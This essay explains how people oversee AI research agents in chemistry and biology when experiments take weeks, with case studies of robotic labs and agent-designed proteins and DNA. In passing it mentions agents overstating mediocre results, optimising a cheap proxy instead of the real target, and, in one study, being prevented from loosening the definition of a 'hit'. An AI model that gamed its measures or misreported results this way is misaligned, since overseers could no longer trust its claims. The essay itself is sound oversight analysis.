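# Overseeing AI research agents when experiments take weeks

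## Why is AI-generated science hard to oversee when experiments are slow?

AI research agents carry out several steps of scientific research, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing results. Most recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), and scientists now use them in chemistry, materials science and biology. Overseeing such an agent means deciding which of its claims to believe, which to test and which to act on. A computer can often check claims in mathematics and programming, but claims in the laboratory sciences usually have to be tested in a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical materials. They have to make a sample and measure it, and the measurement may arrive weeks after the claim.

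An AI agent looking for a protein that will stick to a particular target might propose five hundred candidates a day, while the group's laboratory can properly test only about five a month. Testing one day's proposals would then take more than eight years. These numbers are illustrative, and their ratio comes from *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality*, an essay on the oversight of such systems. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) put one round of protein or antibody testing at three to six weeks, because the laboratory has to synthesise a gene, put it into cells, grow them and purify the protein before measuring binding. Their own study used aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein, partly because a round takes only about ten days.

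The ground truth is the fact the overseer is trying to determine, here whether a given protein binds. The feedback delay is the time between a claim and the experimental result that bears on it.

Scalable oversight refers to ways that limited or weaker overseers can supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. The term dates from 2016 and, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), first meant the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Slow experiments fit the older definition better, because a chemist may understand all five hundred molecules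 on the list and still not know which ones bind. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point about AI-written code, whose volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

### Fast checks and slow ones

A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows. Like a compiler or a software test, it gives a result in seconds, and Cutts and colleagues think this is why repeated search by AI agents works so well in mathematics and software. But Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the checker verifies only the formal proof. Whether the formal statement means the same as the conjecture mathematicians cared about is a separate, weaker judgement.

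Machine-learning experiments take longer, since training a model can take hours or days. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, recommends writing tests into the experimental plan so that people can monitor a long run. It also recommends reading the raw logs rather than the agent's account of them, because LLMs tend to find signal in errors and to be too optimistic about mediocre results. Anyone with the code, data and random seeds can in principle repeat such an experiment, but these materials are often missing. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

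A biological or materials experiment is expensive and takes weeks, and the result usually answers only part of the question. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that agents in biomedicine have to learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback" and reason over days to months. They contrast this with mathematics, where a program can score a candidate solution with negligible compute, often as soon as another program generates it. Generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates this way has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades.

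A slow check can still be a good one. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard it is for an agent to influence the verdict. Formal proof comes first, executable tests second, and physical experiments share third place with simulators. Human experts come sixth, since a fluent argument can mislead them, and an AI model's own opinion comes last. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives a reason for trusting experiments: observations may be noisy and nature hard to understand, but nature is not trying to deceive anybody. Until an experiment finishes, however, the overseer lacks its result, which is the most valuable check, and most of the checks available sooner rank lower.

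### What the wait does to training and to belief

Delay hurts the training of an agent because reinforcement learning works by trying something, receiving a score and adjusting, and slow experiments produce few scores. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that how easily AI can be trained on a task depends on five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it grades solutions instead of only passing or failing them. When these hold, a neural network can take many learning steps and learn a lot from each. A test that runs in ten seconds allows 8,640 attempts a day, one after another, while a round of protein experiments that takes three to six weeks allows between eight and seventeen a year.

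Large batches partly make up for slow feedback. In the aptamer study, agents designed about 1,000 candidates per round. None of the 167 newly designed candidates for binding thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, worked in the first round, but 26% did in the second and 42% in the third. So agents can learn from three rounds of feedback if each round returns enough data. But three rounds at ten days each take a month, and at the pace of the protein experiments they would have taken nine to eighteen weeks. In the first batch, the working part of each strand tended to pair with the short sequences attached to it for copying, and nothing exposed this fault until the first results came in.

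Bigger batches do little to solve the separate problem of deciding whether to believe an agent. A funder, journal editor or laboratory head has to act on a claim before the experimental results arrive. Bowman and colleagues describe an experimental design, "sandwiching", that resembles this situation. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and only at the end of each cycle do experts check whether they succeeded. The long-term aim is a method good enough to succeed on the first attempt, before any expert correction. People overseeing a wet-lab project are in the non-experts' position while they wait for results, and the experiment takes the place of the experts.

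The resemblance is limited, though, because the trial that Bowman and colleagues ran used multiple-choice questions with an answer key. They could immediately score how well people did with an AI assistant (about ten percentage points better than the assistant alone). In a laboratory project, no one has the correct answers while the overseers deliberate.

While an experiment runs, the agent keeps proposing ideas, and the later ones build on earlier ones that nobody has tested. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much real checking it has had. A laboratory can follow an agent's recommendation for months before anyone notices that the agent was improving a proxy that is quicker or cheaper to measure than the quantity that matters.

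### Delay, cost, noise and the wrong measurement

Slow feedback tends to come with three other problems. It helps to distinguish them, because a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. A larger budget would pay for more participants but would not shorten the study. Running more tests in parallel does not remove the delay either, since an aptamer round yields about a thousand results, but only after ten days.

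The cost of a check is the money, materials and skilled attention it uses. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that this cost alone is misleading, and defines an effective cost, c/κ, where c is the cost of the check and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisive its evidence is. A difficult mathematical proof may take experts months to read, so c is large, but κ is close to 1 because reading it settles the matter. A simulation may have a c near zero and still have a high effective cost if it fails to capture the mechanism of interest, because κ is then small.

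Noise is variation between measurements of the same thing. More repeats reduce it but take more lab work, and they don't help when the test measures the wrong thing. In the aptamer study, the agents looked for DNA that binds to myoglobin, a muscle protein, and filled much of the first two rounds with a folded DNA shape called the G-quadruplex. In the second round, the laboratory also tested the candidates against other proteins, and 72 of the 89 binders in that comparison bound to those too, so they weren't specific to myoglobin. More measurements of myoglobin binding would not have revealed this. It took an experimental control, which is a comparison that shows whether an effect has the supposed cause. The agents moved to other shapes in the third round.

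The κ of You and colleagues combines noise and wrong measurement in one number, although repeating an experiment reduces only the noise. Their effective cost, c/κ, also leaves out delay. A cheap, decisive test that takes a year would therefore score very well, even though it would be useless to someone who has to decide this month.

### Cheap claims, expensive tests

Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has made plausible ideas easier to produce. A convincing paper used to require expertise, labour and time, which roughly filtered what reached reviewers. AI has weakened this filter without making verification comparably easier. Ma doubts that better models alone will fix this, because improved generation lets one person produce many more claims at once,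 while checkers have to apply any improvement in checking claim by claim.

Ma's argument concerns papers and the reasoning in them. It seems stronger for wet-lab claims, because an AI reviewer may learn to read faster, but cells will still take time to grow. The imbalance is not inevitable, however. Cutts and colleagues reduced the cost of testing an aptamer to about three dollars, and agents could also help design better controls or search for evidence against their own proposals. How far checking lags behind will vary by field.

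You et al. quantify the lag with a model built for peer review, whose quantities also apply to experiments. Let R be the number of claims that arrive in a month, C the effective amount of checking each one needs, and B the amount of checking people can do in a month. "Verification pressure" is R × C / B. At 1 or below, the checkers keep up. Above 1, they can check only a fraction q of the claims, equal to 1 divided by the pressure. If 500 claims arrive in a month, each needs one decisive test, and people can run only five tests, the pressure is 100 and q is 1%. The other 99% must be judged by proxies, such as a computer score or an expert's impression.

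The model also gives the correlation between the scores that claims receive and their true quality:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

Here r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance of true quality. Suppose, again as an illustration, that r is 1. With 1% of claims tested, ρ is about 0.71. Running ten times as many experiments would raise ρ only to 0.74. Halving the proxy's typical error instead would cut r to 0.25 and raise ρ to 0.90 with no extra experiments.

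This result deserves some suspicion because the formula leaves out the data that extra experiments supply for improving the proxy. It also assumes that the proxy's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to true quality. An agent that searches thousands of candidates for the highest score will tend to pick those whose scores are too high, and You and colleagues note that this kind of search can make the proxy's errors worse.

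### Confirmed at what level?

Suppose the experiment finally comes back positive. It is tempting to say that the laboratory has confirmed the agent's claim, but the word is empty until somebody names the level of the claim. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, states the principle as "validation does not determine claim level", and pairs what a given kind of evidence supports with the stronger statement that it leaves unsupported. If selected assays (laboratory tests that each measure one property of a sample) favour an agent's drug hypothesis, the hypothesis has support under those assay conditions. It is not yet a therapy, or an established biological mechanism. Li's name for the slide from the weaker statement to the stronger one is "claim drift". Five levels are enough for most purposes:

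| Level of support | What people have to go on | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Computational candidate | A model or agent picked it out from data or a simulation | Whether it behaves that way in the physical world |
| Laboratory support | One group measured the predicted property in a real sample | Whether the result depends on that group, assay or batch |
| Independent replication | A separate group obtained the same result | Why it happens, and how widely it holds |
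| Causal mechanism | Researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed as predicted | Whether it matters outside the experimental system |
| Use in practice | It works for patients or in a product, at acceptable cost and risk | Rare and long-term effects |

The order is not strict, since a drug can help patients before anyone understands how. Different parts of a project can also sit at different levels. Ding and colleagues warn that people often trust a system's interpretation because the best-tested part of its output is credible. In their example, a self-driving materials laboratory certifies that a particular sample has a particular measured property, but the wider conclusions need separate checks. Even the sample's identity can be in doubt, as the dispute over the materials from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic compounds, showed.

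The aptamer results reach the second level. Cutts and colleagues remeasured the binding of eight of the thrombin candidates one at a time, using a different method, and the two sets of measurements agreed closely (a correlation of 0.90). This makes an artefact of the first method less likely, but it is not independent replication because the same team was testing its own designs.

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that agents running on the company's model Claude had found an enzyme system with features reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the discovery as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. What the system does was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. Another group can use a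 computer to check whether the pattern exists in the DNA data, but learning what the enzymes do in a living cell requires experiments, and what anyone could use them for is a further question. The feedback delay therefore depends on what is being checked, and may be ten days for laboratory support but many years for use in practice.

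## What do AI-run laboratories do today, and what is left to people?

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving lab, robots run experiments and software chooses at least some of them. The lab works in a closed loop, where the results of one set of experiments determine the next, and one pass from design to results is called a round. Some parts of the loop can be automated while people still do others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, note that a robot can pipette from a script without adapting, and that an optimisation program can choose experiments while a person does all the handling. They assess the whole system, including the people, because a platform's label can hide who sets the objective, who deals with faults and who confirms the result.

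AI-run laboratories are older than LLMs. Ross King designed the first robot scientist, Adam, to carry out experiments and generate new knowledge by itself (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). King's second robot scientist, Eve, looked for drugs by screening a library of compounds, confirming the hits and using what it learned about their chemical structure to develop them further.

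### Who does what in one round

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, reported an unusually well-documented example of an AI-run laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to the laboratory and had it work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Researchers mix the DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. The aim was to make one standard test protein as cheaply as possible per gram. The protein fluoresces, so a machine can measure how much of it a reaction contains by its brightness.

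The table compares the division of labour with that in the aptamer study by Cutts and colleagues, where Google's agents designed the DNA.

| Step in the loop | OpenAI and Ginkgo: cheaper protein | Google: aptamers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People |
| Hypothesis | GPT-5 | Agents |
| Design | GPT-5, within limits that people wrote into software | Agents, for a test that people had fixed |
| Execution | Robots, after people prepared and loaded the materials | People at the bench |
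| Measurement | Robots with a fluorescence reader | People, using a DNA sequencing machine |
| Analysis | GPT-5 | Agents between rounds; people calculated the published results separately |
| Next round | GPT-5 proposed recipes; people bought new reagents and improved materials | Agents proposed sequences; people kept the test conditions constant |

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, says in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that the two companies brainstormed several problems before settling on this one. They also decided that GPT-5 would work on the composition of the mixture and try to minimise the cost in dollars per gram.

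GPT-5 then designed experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells, and each design specified four copies each of 78 recipes, plus standards and controls. For the first round, GPT-5 received no example reactions or earlier results, so the recipes came entirely from what it had learned in training.

A validation program checked every design before it reached the robots. Ginkgo's staff had programmed it with the reagents in stock, their concentrations, the volumes the machines could dispense, and the number of controls and repeats each plate needed. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the check was meant to stop "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by a robot. It worked well for that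 purpose, and only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws.

An experiment that robots can run may still not be worth running. In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues had another LLM play a senior scientist and criticise each design. They used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last they graded GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist written by human experts. They could not establish that the LLM critic helped. The best recipes came from both designs it had scored high and designs it had scored low, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scores.

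Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the robots' instructions, and software filled in the details of each design. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours), and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 then analysed the data, wrote a laboratory notebook entry with its observations and hypotheses, and designed more plates. Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes.

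### The work around the robots

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention in the experiments was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That was still a lot of work. According to their list of contributions, eight people prepared batches of lysate, seven made the DNA template, five made stock solutions, eight loaded and unloaded the robots and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. A few people are listed under more than one task. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that graduate students outside Ginkgo also look after robots remotely.

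Some of the human work improved the quality of the results. In the first round, GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries that copies of the same recipe on the same plate gave very different yields, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean. Finding and fixing the cause took people who could look at the liquids. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

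GPT-5 also kept suggesting reagents that the laboratory did not have. It suggested so many that the team had it rank them, and then bought those that were on sale. After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared lysate. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight for protocol improvements and reagent handling as one of the study's limitations, since laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators".

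### How much of the saving was GPT-5's?

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by a group led by Michael Jewett. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre of reaction.

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. For Jewett's recipe, this was $1,676 divided by 2.4. The new recipe cost $422 per gram and produced 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre cost about $1,283. That is about 23% less than a litre of Jewett's mixture, and it produced more protein.

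The cheaper mixture is harder to credit to GPT-5 than it first seems. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe, and GPT-5 did not choose how much of either to use. Ginkgo's standard workflow put the same amounts into every reaction, 25% lysate by volume (against 30% in Jewett's recipe) and 5 nanomolar DNA (against about 8.7). GPT-5 varied the other ingredients, and their cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these ingredients account for less than a fifth of the saving per litre. Most of the rest came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 may still deserve credit for recipes that gave a high yield with less of the expensive ingredients, although the staff had also improved the lysate.

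The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, when the team made several changes at once. They gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data-analysis software. They let it see more of the experimental record, including raw readings, control results and dispensing errors. They also gave it the preprint in which Jewett's group described the record-holding recipe, with all its supplementary material. In the same round, they began using the better DNA template and lysate. Any of these changes could have produced much of the jump, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

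Jewett told *Nature*, Buntz reports, that GPT-5's recipe was "broadly similar" to the earlier one and that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped. The recipes in the paper share most of their ingredients, in different proportions, and GPT-5's has a few additions and omissions.

However, copying the preprint would not easily explain all of GPT-5's progress. Before it had seen the preprint, GPT-5 proposed replacing expensive RNA building blocks, the nucleotide triphosphates, with cheaper monophosphates, a swap that Jewett's group had found central to reducing costs. GPT-5 also suggested ribose and potassium phosphate, two other ingredients of Jewett's recipe. Costs were falling before the fourth round, and they fell again in the fifth, when the team kept its approach much the same.

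An improvement over several rounds does not show that an LLM was needed. The new study tested about 24 times as many recipes as the 1,231 that Jewett's group had tested, and a conventional optimisation program might also have found a cheaper recipe with that many attempts. Measuring GPT-5's contribution would require giving such a program the same robots, materials and number of plates, and the study did not include this comparison.

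The cost reduction has laboratory support, the second of the five levels set out earlier. One team measured it in real samples, and all its members were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work. The $698 figure comes from Jewett's published numbers because the comparison did not include a side-by-side test at Ginkgo. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in small tubes rather than the robots' screening plates. The team also tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six appeared clearly on a standard gel, and a separate assay detected nine.

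GPT-5's explanations of why its recipes worked are less well supported than the recipes themselves. In the last round, for example, reactions containing spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, while those without it had 0.131. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising the machinery that makes proteins. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes would contain spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. An overseer could reasonably accept the recipe and withhold judgement on the biochemical explanation.

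### Google's agents at the bench

Google has tested two parts of an autonomous laboratory separately. In the aptamer study, agents reasoned about biology while people did the bench work. In a second study, agents controlled real robots, which handled only food colouring and water. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, presents both as building blocks for autonomous wet labs.

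The agents in the aptamer study had considerable freedom in analyzing data and designing sequences. For the second and third rounds, one agent received the raw sequencing counts and did its own statistics, another turned the first agent's report into a strategy, and several more designed sequences. Google then ordered the DNA without anyone editing individual sequences. The agents also recommended changes to the laboratory procedure, such as different salt concentrations and more stringent washing. The researchers recorded these suggestions but did not adopt them, because they wanted the three rounds to be comparable.

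Here too, the agents' contribution is hard to determine. The four tightest thrombin binders that the team measured individually were reworked versions of published DNA motifs. They bound at concentrations of roughly 25 to 133 nanomolar, where a lower number means tighter binding. The entirely new designs in the same test bound only weakly, at more than 1,000 nanomolar, or not detectably. Cutts and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the value of the agents' reasoning would require comparison groups, one whose agents get no laboratory feedback and one that uses the feedback without an LLM's reasoning. The evidence for the binding itself is stronger. Two people on the team screened the third-round pool separately, and their scores correlated at about 0.84, although this is still repetition within one group.

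The robot study, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), introduced VERID, a system that keeps a running computer model of the laboratory bench. The model tracks the position of each object and the amount of liquid in each well. An agent can consult it, and every set of commands has to pass a simulation before the robots receive it. In one case, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the move failed the simulation and the agent used seven tips instead.

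The simulation could not catch problems with how real liquids behave, so Delley and colleagues tested how agents handled these with different amounts of human help. In the first case, an agent tried to dilute dye by half at each step, but the measurements showed a much smaller reduction. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched a side-view video of the wells and found two causes. Dense dye was settling at the bottom, and some pipette tips were partly blocked because they were pressing against the floor of the well. The agent changed its procedure, and the dilutions came out close to the target.

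In the second case, the agent investigated why one of the eight pipette channels seemed to be delivering too little dye. It had used the other seven to stir the trough, so it repeated the test with a different channel left out of the stirring. The apparent fault moved to that channel. The original channel had been working properly, but the other tips had picked up extra dye on their inner walls. People's role was to tell the agent which limitations to accept and which to try to overcome.

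The third case had no human supervision. Agents had to work out what was in four hidden dye mixtures, using a camera and a limited supply of tips and wells. An instrument they could not access scored their answers. An agent that inherited notes from an earlier run averaged an error score of 58, where zero is perfect, while the agent that wrote the notes averaged 307. The improvement may not reflect learning, because the comparison rests on very few runs and some pairs of dyes are much harder to tell apart than others. Another agent scored 85 with no notes. When agents had to commit to the whole experiment at once, the one with inherited notes did slightly worse than its predecessor.

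These results support claims about pipettes, cameras and dye, but they do not yet show that an agent controlling the robots could manage a biological assay, where the correct answer is unknown and the sample may be fragile. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Google calls the system a research prototype and that people still have to review sequences, check experimental plans and supervise the robots.

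Google has also used agents to design proteins that bind to cancer targets. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports binders with laboratory-measured affinities in the single-digit nanomolar range. But in *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), which concerns a protein called FAP, a "hit" was a design that got good enough scores from structure-prediction software. The agents could not change this definition, so they could not make their results look better by loosening it. One campaign generated 19,184 designs, but a hit among them was only a computational candidate until someone made the protein and measured its binding.

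### An agent that picks its own questions

At Ginkgo, people had reduced the goal to a single number before GPT-5 started. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave their system a more open-ended task. In September 2026 they reported updating King's robot Eve with LLMs and automated reasoning, and using the resulting closed loop to study brewer's yeast. They gave the system the results of previous studies and information about the yeast's genome and metabolism. It then identified biological questions, recommended experiments to answer them, evaluated the outcomes and revised its account of the yeast.

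Wik mentions new biological discoveries made with minimal human intervention but names none. The journal article's title refers to "laboratory validation", which here amounts to laboratory support, because the group that built the system also tested its hypotheses. King, the senior author, says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

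Interpretation matters more here than it did at Ginkgo. If GPT-5 proposes a bad recipe, the cost per gram goes up and everyone can see it. A system that chooses its own questions can run a sound experiment that clearly answers a question of little interest, or it can overstate a modest result. No single measurement would reveal either problem, so someone who knows yeast biology has to judge how much the result matters.

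### Systems that hand their hypotheses to people

Several of the best-known "AI scientists" do not operate a laboratory. Xu and colleagues mapped 28 experimental systems and classed 26 as physical. One of the other two was Co-Scientist, a team of Google agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. People then decide which hypotheses to test.

Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, each had a paper in *Nature* in 2026. Both projects looked for new uses for existing drugs, and human laboratories handled the cells. The physical evidence comes from cell assays, in which drug candidates showed promise for leukaemia (Co-Scientist) and eye disease (Robin), according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026). This evidence does not show that any of the drugs would help a patient.

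In the leukaemia work, experts also prioritised the candidates before the laboratory tested them. This was a sensible use of scarce experiments, but the success rate therefore partly reflects the experts' judgement. The aptamer study is a rare test of Co-Scientist without such selection. Google used Co-Scientist to design the first round of sequences, and the laboratory tested them without anyone first picking out the best. No new thrombin candidate worked in that round, though 20 of 196 for myoglobin did. Designing DNA strands is a different task from finding new uses for known drugs, so these rates cannot be applied to the leukaemia work, but they suggest that a few confirmed candidates are weak evidence about the rest of a system's list.

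People who receive an agent's proposals also supply practical knowledge that the agent lacks. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* describes the Virtual Lab, a group of agents whose designs go to human scientists for testing. One researcher, Pak, said the agents "don't really know what we're capable of" or what equipment the laboratory has, so the wet-lab scientists have to pick out the recommendations that interest them. Another, Swanson, said the agents sometimes suggested impractical experiments and were too ready to agree with one another.

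The handover lets people stop a bad idea, because no experiment happens until someone decides to do it. A laboratory like Ginkgo's has no such checkpoint for individual recipes. Nobody could sensibly review 29,527 of them one at a time, so people exercised control mainly through the limits they wrote into the software beforehand and the changes they made between rounds. Zitnik proposes keeping some of the handover even as the loop becomes more automatic. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, and AI would keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would include the failures, which a short list of confirmed drug candidates leaves out.

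## How fast can experiments check an agent's claims?

People use "speed" to mean a laboratory's throughput (the number of experiments it completes in a given time), the number of rounds it runs, or its feedback delay (the wait for any one answer). A laboratory can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Ginkgo's robots tested 29,527 recipes in six months, which is high throughput, but GPT-5 had only five chances to use one round's results in designing the next. An agent needs these rounds whenever one of its claims builds on another.

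### Why more robots may not bring an earlier answer

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives a formula for machine-learning experiments that suits a wet lab just as well. The time one trial takes, τ, has four parts:

τ = running + evaluation + queueing + logging

If N workers run trials side by side, the throughput is

T(N) = N × η / τ

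Here η is 1 if the workers never hold each other up, and lower if they do.

Buying more robots raises N and usually throughput. It does not change the running time, because cells that take two days to respond take two days with any number of robots. Extra robots shorten τ if samples were waiting for a free robot. But if every sample has to pass through the same X-ray machine, extra robots mostly lengthen the line in front of it, and η falls.

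Suppose an agent has made 500 proposals and a laboratory can run five proper tests in a two-week batch. Testing every proposal once takes 100 batches, or 200 weeks, nearly four years. The table shows what happens if the laboratory expands or the test gets quicker. It leaves out the time needed to design each batch.

| Tests per batch | Length of a batch | Wait for the first result | Time to test all 500 once | Most rounds in a year |
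|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 200 weeks | 26 |
| 50 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 |
| 500 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 26 |
| 5 | 1 week | 1 week | 100 weeks | 52 |

Expanding the laboratory a hundredfold clears the whole list in two weeks, but the first result still takes two weeks to arrive. The expansion also doesn't speed up testing of claims that depend on one another. If the agent proposes a chain of six hypotheses, each of which makes sense only once the earlier ones have held up, testing the chain takes at least twelve weeks at two weeks a test, however many stations the laboratory has.

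The 200 weeks are also a minimum. If one test in ten fails for a mechanical reason and has to be rerun, the total rises to about 222 weeks. Testing everything three times would take 600 weeks. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) asks laboratories that report their throughput to state the length of a batch, the number of devices working in parallel and the cost of failed attempts and retries. Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell which row of such a table a laboratory belongs in. In practice, no one would work through all 500 in order, and the choice of which to test first matters a great deal.

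### What the published figures count

The largest published figure for weekly experiments comes from Recursion, a drug-discovery company in Salt Lake City. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells each. Recursion says it grows cells, edits a gene or adds a compound, and runs many replicates of each combination. An experiment therefore seems to be a single well, and 2.2 million would fill about 1,430 plates.

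One of the company's public datasets is about that size. *RxRx3-core* (2025) describes it as 2,222,103 wells covering 17,063 gene knockouts and 1,674 compounds, with each compound at eight concentrations. That is an average of about 119 wells for each gene or compound, including any control wells. At that average, 2.2 million wells a week would test about 19,000 genes and compounds, which would still be remarkable but is less than a hundredth of 2.2 million. The 2.2 million is also a maximum, and the company's website now puts it at "up to 2 million weekly experiments".

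These experiments mainly show how cells look after a change, and a drug programme requires many other kinds of evidence. Recursion reported in its annual report for 2024 that it took an average of just under 13 months to reach a "validated lead", a compound promising enough to develop further, across more than 280 programmes since late 2017. At its stated rate, the laboratory could run more than 100 million experiments in that time. Its other programmes would need much of that capacity, but even a programme with all of it would still have to wait for compounds to be made and for slower tests.

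In the OpenAI and Ginkgo study, an "experiment" is a whole plate. Besides the 480 plates and 29,527 recipes of the six rounds, Smith and colleagues give a larger pair of totals, 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, and news coverage has repeated the 36,000. The larger pair counts everything the team ran in the same six months, so it probably includes follow-up tests and trial plates, although the paper does not account for the extra hundred. (The recipe counts for the individual rounds come to 28,008, a smaller mismatch that is also unexplained.)

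The last three rounds took two months, which leaves about four for the first three. Each half used almost the same number of plates, 242 and then 238, so throughput doubled and the average round shrank from about 40 days to about 20. The reactions did not get faster, since most plates still spent 20 hours in the incubator. Even in the faster half, those 20 hours were only about 4% of an average round. Most of the time went on other things, including working through dozens of plates, designing new ones and preparing materials.

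A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for inorganic compounds in Berkeley, ran far fewer experiments: 21 a day over 17 days, or about 357 in all (Chemistry World, 2024). It was trying to make 57 compounds, according to the amended account that Xu and colleagues cite, so it ran about six experiments per compound. Each experiment appears to be one attempt to make a compound by mixing powders, baking them and examining the product with X-rays.

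| Laboratory | Published figure | What one experiment seems to be | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Up to 2.2 million a week | One well of cells with one gene edit or one dose of a compound | About 19,000 genes and compounds, in a dataset of 2.2 million wells |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5 | 480 in six months | One plate of 78 recipes, four copies each | 29,527 recipes |
| A-Lab | 21 a day for 17 days | One attempt to make and identify a compound | 57 target compounds |

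Comparing labs by wells processed is unfair because some wells or samples take more work than others. Recursion could process the 184,320 wells in Ginkgo's 480 plates in about 14 hours at its peak rate. But Ginkgo's robots had to mix a different recipe of many ingredients for each set of four wells, and each sample at A-Lab needs an oven. Xu and colleagues warn that counts of scans, samples and confirmed claims are not interchangeable, and that elapsed time can leave out preparation and recovery from faults.

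None of the three figures measures the feedback delay either. A lab that completes twenty-one experiments a day could be running them one at a time, at about an hour each, or running about sixty at once, at three days each. Scientific American reports that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A robot can't make powder bake 100 times faster, so most of this speedup presumably comes from handling many samples together and working through the night.

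### Where the time goes

Some of the delay comes from the material being tested. With a common way of switching off genes for an imaging experiment, researchers must wait 48 hours before they can stain and photograph the cells. A round of protein experiments takes three to six weeks. Tests of ageing are the slowest, because the only direct way to learn how many charges a battery survives is to keep charging it until it wears out.

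Researchers can sometimes avoid this wait by measuring an early predictor of the result. In a battery study that Xu and colleagues discuss, a model predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles, and an optimisation program used these predictions to screen 224 fast-charging procedures in 16 days. Because the screening relied on predicted lifetimes, the team still had to run a separate validation. This approach saves time if the early cycles are a good guide to the later ones.

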